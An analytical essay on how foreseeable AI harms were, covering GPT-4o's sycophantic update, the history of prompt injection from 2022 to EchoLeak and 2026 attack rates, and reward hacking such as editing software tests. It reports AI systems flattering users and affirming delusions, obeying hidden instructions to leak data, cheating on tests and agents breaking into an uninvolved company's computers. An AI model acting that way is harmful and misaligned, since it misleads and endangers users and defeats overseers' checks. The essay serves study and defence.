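To look for the cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better answer. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

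Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model that has not yet had preference training agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80%. The developer shows people pairs of answers, and they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A preference model, which learns to predict these choices, then gives agreeing answers a slightly higher score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

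Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this last step does. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, their result simplifies to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the difference between the two scores, and β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores and away from its original behaviour. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, a 55% preference for agreement corresponds to a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Before training, the chatbot agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. After training, it agrees 23% of the time with β at 1, 41% with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10. If people prefer corrections, the gap is negative and the same training makes the chatbot agree less. Training also has little effect if the chatbot almost never agreed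 before.

The reasoning behind the formula was available before the cut-off date, although the formula itself came later. Cotra had argued that rewarding approval could produce a model that seeks it, and Sharma and colleagues had measured the preference for agreement and found it in preference models too. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

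The effect on the finished assistants was less clear. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 give more biased feedback and repeat users' errors more often. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers, some forms of sycophancy decreased. The model was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. A developer who had read the paper would have known that rewarding approval might increase sycophancy, but would have had to test each model to find out whether it did.

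Ratings from a chatbot's own users may be more biased toward sycophancy than ratings from paid workers. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between corrections of someone else's misconception and sycophantic answers to it, but a ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button is often judging whether the chatbot was right to agree with them.

### What OpenAI had published by April 2025

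OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, had a rule against sycophancy. The version dated 11 April states that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The rule alone proves little, but its examples show how broadly OpenAI understood the problem. In one, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and an answer that only praises it breaks the rule. In another, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, and the assistant may not promise that she will.

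OpenAI had also studied how people become attached to ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appeared earlier in April. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and carried out a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people. The trial assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT but did not fix how much they used it, so this pattern may have arisen because lonely people used it more.

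The introduction contains a more direct warning. Citing 2024 work by Williams and colleagues, the researchers describe "social reward hacking", in which a model uses sycophancy or mirroring to get better ratings from users. They add that an emotionally engaging chatbot may manipulate people in ways that harm their well-being over time. OpenAI's own researchers had described both risks before the update went out.

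### OpenAI's account of the launch

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

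OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But an A/B test that measures whether people like the answers has the same weakness as training on thumbs-up clicks, because flattery improves the score in both. The test was therefore more likely to make flattery look like an improvement than to reveal it as a problem.

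Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while". Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the launch process. It therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results and satisfied users. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

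Most of these admissions are believable because they are against OpenAI's interest, but the staff discussions and the testers' comments count only as private knowledge. The remark that the model felt slightly off also comes from a summary OpenAI wrote after the failure, when hindsight bias could have made a vague comment seem more important. The testers' original notes would show how many of them said it, how strongly, and whether they had said the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble.

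### Verdicts at three levels

Sycophancy was a known failure mode by April 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had measured it, Sharma's group had found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had forbidden it. The finding was well beyond a minority opinion on Howells's scale.

Researchers also knew that rewarding a model for pleasing users could make it sycophantic, though not in enough detail to predict the result of a particular training run. OpenAI could fairly say that the published experiments had mixed results, and that thumbs-down clicks are useful because they usually mean something has gone wrong. But the company was adding the kind of reward researchers had warned about, which was a strong reason to measure sycophancy in this update, even if earlier updates had not needed it.

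It is harder to judge whether the severity was foreseeable. OpenAI could not have learned from any paper how its changes would interact, and it describes no similar failure in its other major updates to GPT-4o. That would be a good defence if OpenAI had been able only to predict the outcome, but it had the finished model before the launch and could have compared it with the version already in use. Staff could have given both versions a few hundred weak poems, bad business plans and angry messages, and counted how often each version praised or encouraged the user. Sharma's questions had been available for 18 months. OpenAI could therefore have known that the update was markedly more sycophantic than its predecessor, though not which particular replies users would receive.

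This verdict assumes that such a comparison would have detected the change. It probably would have, since the problem was clear to OpenAI within three days of the rollout. But OpenAI has not said whether the public tests would have detected it, and a test with only factual questions might have missed it.

The comparison would have required some prompts, two versions of a model and perhaps a few days of delay. That burden was small relative to the possible harm to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. Under the Hand formula, even a low probability of serious harm would have justified the comparison.

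OpenAI could object that the earlier papers studied something different from telling people that their ideas are brilliant or their suspicions are justified. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with users' opinions, Wei and colleagues added tests of agreement with false sums, and much of the work by Sharma and colleagues concerned factual questions.

The objection fails for flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised poems and arguments more when users said they had written them, and the haiku in OpenAI's own rule is an example of the same behavior. The objection is stronger for encouraging anger, impulsive decisions or delusions, because researchers published two of the more relevant tests only in May 2025. ELEPHANT measures whether models validate people who ask for personal advice. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al.,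 2025) tracks how quickly a model gives in when a user keeps pressing. A developer in April would have had to write such tests itself, but they would have been a small extension of existing ones, because a delusion about being watched is also a false belief that the user wants confirmed. The court in the English frostbite case reasoned similarly when it treated an unusual injury as a variant of a familiar one.

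### Whether psychological harm was foreseeable

The lawsuits over GPT-4o raise a separate question, because someone could foresee that a chatbot would flatter people without foreseeing that anyone would be hurt. A San Francisco judge has coordinated a group of these suits so that one court can handle their shared issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, including the one brought by Adam Raine's family, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. New suits have followed, including one in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT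 encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, July 2026).

Few of these claims can be about the withdrawn update alone, because it was in use for less than a week. Raine died on 11 April 2025, before the rollout began, so the relevant decisions in his case are the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and the updates that followed. An investigator would have to repeat the procedure with those dates, and Phang's study, for example, would then be too late to count.

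The evidence supports calling emotional dependence a known risk by 24 April 2025, because OpenAI had mentioned it in GPT-4o's system card and then studied it in thousands of users. It was at least knowable that an agreeable chatbot might strengthen a delusion or encourage a suicidal person. OpenAI knew that models tend to accept users' false beliefs, and it knew that some users were in distress, since it already tested answers about suicide before launches. A tester could have posed as someone who thinks the neighbours are sending coded messages, continued the conversation for twenty turns, and checked whether the model affirmed the belief.

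OpenAI wrote in its review that people were bringing intimate problems to ChatGPT more often than a year earlier. This helps its case for May 2024 more than for April 2025, because when Phang and colleagues surveyed users in November 2024, both ordinary and very heavy users of the voice mode acknowledged that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. But neither this research nor the earlier sycophancy papers estimated how often a conversation might end in serious injury or death, so a developer could have foreseen the danger without being able to say, even roughly, how many people it threatened.

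In a related Florida case, OpenAI has described the harm much more narrowly. A woman is suing the company over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument concerns the exact incident, and exact incidents are nearly always unforeseeable, but the general risk that a chatbot might encourage a violent user could still have been foreseeable. The evidence on sycophancy bears only on whether a chatbot agrees too readily with violent ideas, which is a separate failure from a company not reporting a threat.

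Federal judge Richard Seeborg has allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg to proceed with a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. The estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, has a separate case in a California court, and OpenAI argued that the family was improperly using two courts at once. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg found the allegations different enough for both cases to continue. His ruling and the order coordinating the California cases are procedural and don't decide whether the harm was foreseeable or whether ChatGPT caused it. Causation may be harder for the plaintiffs to prove, since a person can already be seriously ill before turning to a chatbot for support.

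### Which explanations have held up

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) weakens the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. The paper applies three sycophancy tests to three small models, using the copies their developers released after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, for example, one model's score rose from 47.5% after pretraining to 74.5% after instruction tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training.

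Yao and colleagues think much of the older disagreement arose because researchers were measuring two behaviours under one name. They compared 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, which is close to what Perez and colleagues had measured. The second behaviour, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. In the one family they could follow from the base model onwards, it appeared with instruction tuning, and preference training then reduced it. This distinction does not explain why Perez and nostalgebraist got different results from the same kind of question.

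Evidence also contradicts the claim that larger models are generally more sycophantic. Hong and colleagues tested 17 models and found that larger ones were better at resisting pressure over several turns.

The narrower claim, that rewarding approval can strengthen an existing tendency, has held up better. Shapira and colleagues found that preference models often score agreement too highly, and that training on those scores changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. But the size of the bias depends on who gives the ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study for Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences. Overall, people favoured more agreeable answers only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. The exception most relevant to GPT-4o came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers. When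 a user there made an unfounded moral or personal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Among annotators whom researchers had recruited in five countries to study differences in values, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

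Comparing the finished update with the previous version would have worked as a precaution whichever stage of training caused the sycophancy. OpenAI could argue that the explanation most researchers favoured in April 2025 was incomplete, and that a developer who followed it might have looked for the cause in the wrong stage, but this would matter only if removing the cause had been the only precaution. Measuring how much the thumbs-up signal contributed would require training the update again without it, and only OpenAI has the models and data to do that.

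## Prompt injection before AI assistants could read web pages and email

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. Developers can't fix this by going back to a previous version, as OpenAI did with the flattering update to GPT-4o, because the weakness comes from the way language models take in text. Researchers described it publicly in September 2022, five months before Microsoft connected a chatbot to web search, and it still has no complete fix. An investigator therefore has to establish both when the flaw was discovered and when it became known that nobody knew how to remove it.

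### One stream of text

An application built on a language model usually combines its developer's instructions with text from other sources and sends the result to the model. An email assistant, for example, may send a request for a summary, followed by the email. The model predicts the next token from all of this text, and nothing in that process reliably separates the request from the email. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to prompt injection to this lack of separation.

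In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

The candidate in this example never uses the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves the text in a document, web page or email for someone else's assistant to read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chatbot.

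Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, and they can label outside text as data or screen it for suspicious wording. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but they don't fully separate instructions from data, because the model still predicts from all the text at once.

### What older computer security had already taught

Programmers had met a similar problem in databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name in a login form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

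Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). On a shared computer, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved some of its output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, gave it as the output location, and the compiler overwrote it. An email assistant is in the compiler's position when it can open its owner's files and also reads messages from strangers.

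People could have predicted prompt injection from this older knowledge before anyone demonstrated it. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, those developers built applications by joining their own instructions to other people's text. Anyone who knew about SQL injection had a reason to ask what would happen if that text contained an instruction, and could have tried it in a minute. Preamble, a security company that found the flaw in 2022, mentions its broad knowledge of traditional secure coding in its account of the discovery, *5 Years of Defending AI*.

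The date when the flaw became knowable is harder to establish. A test in 2020 might have given an unclear result, because a model that often ignored its developer's instructions would often have ignored an attacker's too. By the spring of 2022, OpenAI's models followed instructions well enough that a developer who ran the test would have found the flaw.

But the comparison with SQL injection also suggested that prompt injection could be fixed. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Simon Willison hoped that developers would one day be able to send instructions and data separately, though he did not know how feasible this was. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time. David C calls the comparison dangerous for this reason and prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently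 confusable deputy". A developer in 2022 could therefore have foreseen the flaw from older knowledge and still reasonably expected someone to fix it.

### The public record, September 2022 to February 2023

The first public account appears to be *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, which Preamble staff and a Tufts University researcher submitted on 5 September 2022. It described "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) asked models to classify items, then added an instruction to give a wrong answer. In their GPT-3 example, the model chose the wrong answer by a margin of nearly 14%. Three older models followed the added instruction in 42.5% to 67.5% of cases. The problem had no agreed name yet, so a search of paper titles for "prompt injection" would miss this one.

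About a week later, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text but followed the instructions in the text instead. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in an article on 12 September. He wrote that Goodside had posted the examples "yesterday", but the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database shows a tweet stamped 12 September. Different time zones would explain the one-day difference, which matters only if a cut-off date falls on one of those two days.

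News of the flaw spread quickly. The technology site Hackaday (2022) explained it on 16 September. Clark (2022) covered it on 19 September in issue 303 of *Import AI*, a newsletter that many AI researchers read, and warned that "attackers only need to win once while defenders need to win every day". The same issue described a start-up's model that could operate a web browser, so readers could see that language models would soon do more than answer questions.

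On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. People soon found they could make it post almost anything by putting instructions in their tweets.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), submitted on 17 November, studied two forms of the attack: replacing the application's task with another, and making the model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. It found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. The paper won an award at a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. On 5 December, the security firm NCC Group published an explanation of the attack, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022).

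Most of this work studied people who typed the hostile text themselves. In *More than you've asked for*, first released on 23 February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues instead placed the text in material that an assistant looks up. They built a mock assistant on one of OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching, opening web pages, reading an address book and sending email. An instruction hidden in a mock Wikipedia page redirected the assistant, even though the instruction made up only 1.8% of the text the model was reading. In another test, the assistant read a hostile email and forwarded it to every contact.

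The first version reports that the models often stopped following the attacker's instructions and that Greshake and colleagues could not check whether real products had the flaw. A later version, with a different title, reports successful attacks on Bing Chat. That version also mentions ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI announced in late March, so an investigator with an earlier cut-off date can't use it.

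### What a private report proves

OpenAI heard about the flaw four months before the public did. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and received confirmation within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, according to an older copy of the page, suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. It made the report public on 22 September, after Goodside's examples had spread.

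Preamble sells AI security and has an interest in being credited with the discovery. Its page now has a 2026 date and links to the NCC Group article from December 2022, so someone has edited it since it first appeared. But the paper by Branch and colleagues mentioned a report to OpenAI before there was any public credit to compete for. That makes the basic claim believable, though the exact dates rest on Preamble's copies of the emails. OpenAI's records could confirm them.

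Even if the dates are right, a confirmation of receipt shows only that the message arrived, not who read it. The security company PromptArmor says it reported a way to steal data through OpenAI's log viewer, and that the report was closed as "not applicable" after four follow-ups. OpenAI later said that it hadn't seen the report because a contractor, Bugcrowd, had handled it. That is a legitimate answer to the question of what OpenAI's staff knew, but a poor excuse for their not knowing, because OpenAI chose the contractor.

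Preamble's emails are evidence that OpenAI knew of the flaw and that its competitors could have found it. The flaw was knowable in May 2022, since a small company found it using a product that anyone could buy access to. But Google's staff could not have read the emails, so the flaw was not accessible knowledge for Google between May and September 2022. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and may have heard about the report, but an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI passed it on.

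Researchers usually keep a vulnerability report confidential so that the company can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. But in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, Preamble writes that GPT-3 had no quick fix and that the vulnerability was still there months later. Meanwhile, other developers kept building applications without knowing about it. Keeping the report confidential probably did little harm in 2022, because few of those applications could open private files or send messages.

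### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot on 7 February 2023. The question is whether people could have foreseen at launch that the chatbot might obey instructions in a web page it had looked up. The Twitter bot was already a known example of this kind of harm, in which an outsider takes control of a chatbot's answers.

The mechanism is harder to judge, because Greshake and colleagues published 16 days after the release. Microsoft could say that in earlier examples, people attacked a model through its own input box. But the Twitter bot had obeyed text that strangers posted on a public site, and Microsoft was about to let a model read pages that anyone could write. A tester could have checked for the problem by putting an instruction on a private web page and asking the chatbot to summarise the page. This narrower mechanism was therefore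 knowable, and a critic could reasonably argue that it was already known.

No one could have predicted the exact incidents. In one, reported within ten days of the launch, Bing Chat became hostile towards a user who had written a critical post about it and then asked it to look him up. Greshake and colleagues treat this as an accidental injection, but the example is doubtful because the post seems to have changed the chatbot's attitude rather than given it an instruction.

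Whether Microsoft was to blame also depends on what an attacker could have achieved. A chatbot that reads public pages and writes answers can mislead its user, or get them to reveal personal details, but it can't open the user's files. Microsoft therefore had good reason to run the test and warn users, but much less reason to cancel the launch.

### ChatGPT plugins, March 2023

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, six weeks after the launch of Bing Chat. The plugins let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services, so an attacker could now hope to make it take actions as well as give false answers.

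By then the mechanism was known. Greshake and colleagues had published a paper on it four weeks earlier, using an OpenAI model and a mock assistant with tools much like the ones OpenAI was adding. The paper also describes a test on ChatGPT itself. When the researchers pasted in an article with an instruction in the middle to talk like a pirate, ChatGPT did so for the rest of the conversation. This result weakens the objection OpenAI could make that the mock assistant was artificial and that ChatGPT had more safety training.

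Four weeks is enough time to repeat a published test, though not to redesign a product. If Preamble's dates are right, OpenAI had known about the underlying flaw for more than ten months. The public record was already enough for another company launching a similar product that day to foresee the problem.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's emails and documents. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from it by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and leak the data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May. Aim Security made it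 public on 11 June under the name EchoLeak, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

A suitable cut-off date is 1 January 2025, just before the discovery. By then the kind of harm and the mechanism were both known, and the defences in Copilot show that Microsoft knew of them. Copilot already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a rule limiting which websites its interface could contact. Greshake and colleagues had also reported their findings to Microsoft in 2023, according to the later version of their paper.

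EchoLeak worked by combining gaps that Aim Security had found in each of the defences. No one appears to have published this combination before. It could probably still have been found earlier, since outsiders found it without access to Microsoft's code and there was good reason to look. But a flaw can seem easier to find once someone has found it. Aim Security's records of how long the work took and how many other ideas failed would show how much Microsoft could have been expected to find.

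EchoLeak is an exception to the rule that the exact incident can almost never be known in advance, because it was a software fault, which testers can search for. An actual theft, with a particular attacker and victim, would have been as unpredictable as other incidents.

| Product and cut-off date | Kind of harm | Mechanism | Exact incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | Known | Knowable | Unknowable |
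| ChatGPT plugins, 23 March 2023 | Known | Known | Unknowable |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 1 January 2025 | Known | Known | Probably knowable |

Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, because there had been no confirmed breaches. That would be a weak defence for Microsoft. Nobody could steal a company's files through an AI assistant until companies gave assistants access to their files, so the lack of earlier thefts was little evidence that the risk was low.

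Microsoft made a second decision when it kept Copilot running after Aim Security's report. From January to May, it knew about the exact flaw and its customers did not. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. If Microsoft could have offered these options in January, it had a temporary precaution, though one that would have made Copilot less useful. In Microsoft's defence, a sudden change might have alerted attackers, and no one is known to have been harmed. Microsoft's internal discussions from those months would matter more for judging this decision than anything published.

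### When it became known that there was no cure

Four days after naming the problem, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). He wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, and that he wanted to be confident he could secure his software before committing to ship it. At that point, a solution might still have been found. Greshake and colleagues still described the value of further training as an open question in February 2023, and Willison published a more pessimistic note that April.

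Official opinion changed more slowly. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had said two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C wrote that there was a good chance it would never be properly fixed. OpenAI admitted the same month that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the security nonprofit OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

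A developer who launched an assistant in early 2023 could still have hoped for a complete fix for prompt injection. By January 2025, developers had been able to read for almost two years that there might never be one, though the NCSC had not yet said so. A developer launching in 2026 has to assume that some attacks will succeed and plan for them.

### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

The remaining risk depends on the model, the product and the attacker's persistence. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models working as agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that no model resisted every attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

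In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed 78.6% suggests that attacks nearly always failed on some tasks and succeeded easily on others, so a developer can't work out the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate alone.

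Later models did better on some tests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, published in July, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that in the same month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all by exploiting the same underlying flaw.

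Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that, according to OpenAI's October figures, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, the kind an email assistant faces. Progress on direct attacks can therefore hide a larger risk from indirect ones. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across a range of models. It also found that newer models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

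These rates come from different tests and can't be ranked together. Comparing models within one test can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses a Gray Swan attack program that had practised against Claude models, and advises caution in comparing its results across models. All the figures indicate that a developer who tests thoroughly should expect to find some successful attacks.

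### Releasing a product with a flaw nobody can fix

Once a flaw is known and has no complete fix, a developer can foresee new attacks but cannot fully prevent them. The dispute then becomes whether the developer should have released the product at all.

The case for release begins with the fact that people accept imperfect security in many useful products. Companies still use email, although criminals use it to deceive employees every day. A developer can also limit the damage from an attack it can't prevent. Preamble, which has an incentive to stress the danger, writes that prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022 because models then had no connection to outside systems. A developer could keep some of that protection by letting an assistant read web pages but not send messages, or by asking the user to approve each payment. Warnings let customers decide whether to accept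 the remaining risk, and experience with real users helps developers improve their defences.

Warnings work only if customers receive them and can act on them. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI's October 2025 launch post for its ChatGPT Atlas browser had mostly left prompt injection to a system card for an earlier product. OpenAI's head of security then discussed it in detail on Twitter, where many of the browser's users would never see it. Even a well-informed employee could not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack needed no click and left no visible sign. An assistant may also leak the data of people who do not use it.

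Another argument against release is that attackers can exploit even a low failure rate. A rate of 1% would be excellent for a machine that breaks at random, but an attacker can try again, or send the same email to 10,000 companies and expect about 100 successes. Anthropic reached roughly that rate for its browser agent in November 2025, against a program that combined and adapted known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. David C concludes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He also points out that websites suffered about a decade of break-ins through SQL injection, a fixable flaw, before safer habits spread.

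Both arguments are right about some products. An assistant is most dangerous when it can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A developer can limit what an attacker steals by removing any one of these abilities, however often the model is fooled. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the company's files. Ordinary software can enforce the rule without relying on the model's judgement, but the assistant becomes less useful.

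By this standard, it was reasonable to release Bing Chat with warnings and limits in February 2023. Copilot is the harder case, because by 2025 it had all three features. Microsoft's rule about websites was the right sort of precaution, since it was meant to stop data from leaving even if an injection succeeded, and Microsoft could fairly say that it had taken the flaw seriously. But a company that combines private files with strangers' emails, knowing that some injections will get through, relies heavily on the barriers around the model. It needs to test those barriers together, as a skilled attacker would, because an attacker needs only one route through them.

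## Reward hacking before the coding models of 2025 and the Hugging Face attack of 2026

Reward hacking is when a model cheats on the measure it is scored by. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't require anyone to plant an instruction. Researchers had recorded examples in games for years before coding models began cheating on software tests in early 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. How foreseeable the break-in was depends on how much people could have learned from the earlier, mostly harmless cases.

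### How a passing test can reward cheating

Suppose a developer gives a coding model a faulty program that calculates postage. Three automatic tests each compare the program's price for a parcel with the correct price, and the model earns a point if all three pass. The model can earn the point by finding and fixing the fault. It can also cheat and earn the same point with much less work, either by editing the tests to accept the wrong prices or by making the program recognise the three test parcels and print the expected answers.

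In reinforcement learning, whatever earns points becomes more common, so even rare cheating can spread. Suppose the model cheats in 5% of its attempts and always succeeds, while 30% of its honest attempts succeed. Cheating then makes up about 15% of the successful attempts, so if training makes the model copy those attempts, it will cheat about 15% of the time after one round, 37% after two and 66% after three.

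Cheating spreads faster when the task is harder. One round raises cheating from 5% to about 5.5% when the honest success rate is 90%, but to 84% when the honest success rate is 1%. If the task is impossible, every successful attempt is a cheat. Real training is more gradual, and developers try to catch and penalise cheats, but a developer looking for reward hacking should still start with tasks that are very hard or broken.

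### From boat races to test files, 2016 to 2024

In June 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In one example, a cleaning robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes. They also warned that an agent might tamper with the process that calculates its reward. They suggested keeping the agent away from that process with a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires, which would alert staff if an agent exploited one.

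OpenAI published a real example that December. It had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

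Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of such cases in 2018, and it had about 60 entries by 2020. Most came from games and simulations, but one involved software tests. Researchers scored a code-repair program by comparing its output with the correct output, which they had stored in a file. The program deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a match. Tampering with tests was therefore on record before language models could write useful code. The list shows that many kinds of cheating were possible, but it doesn't show how common each kind was, because people add an example only when an agent has cheated.

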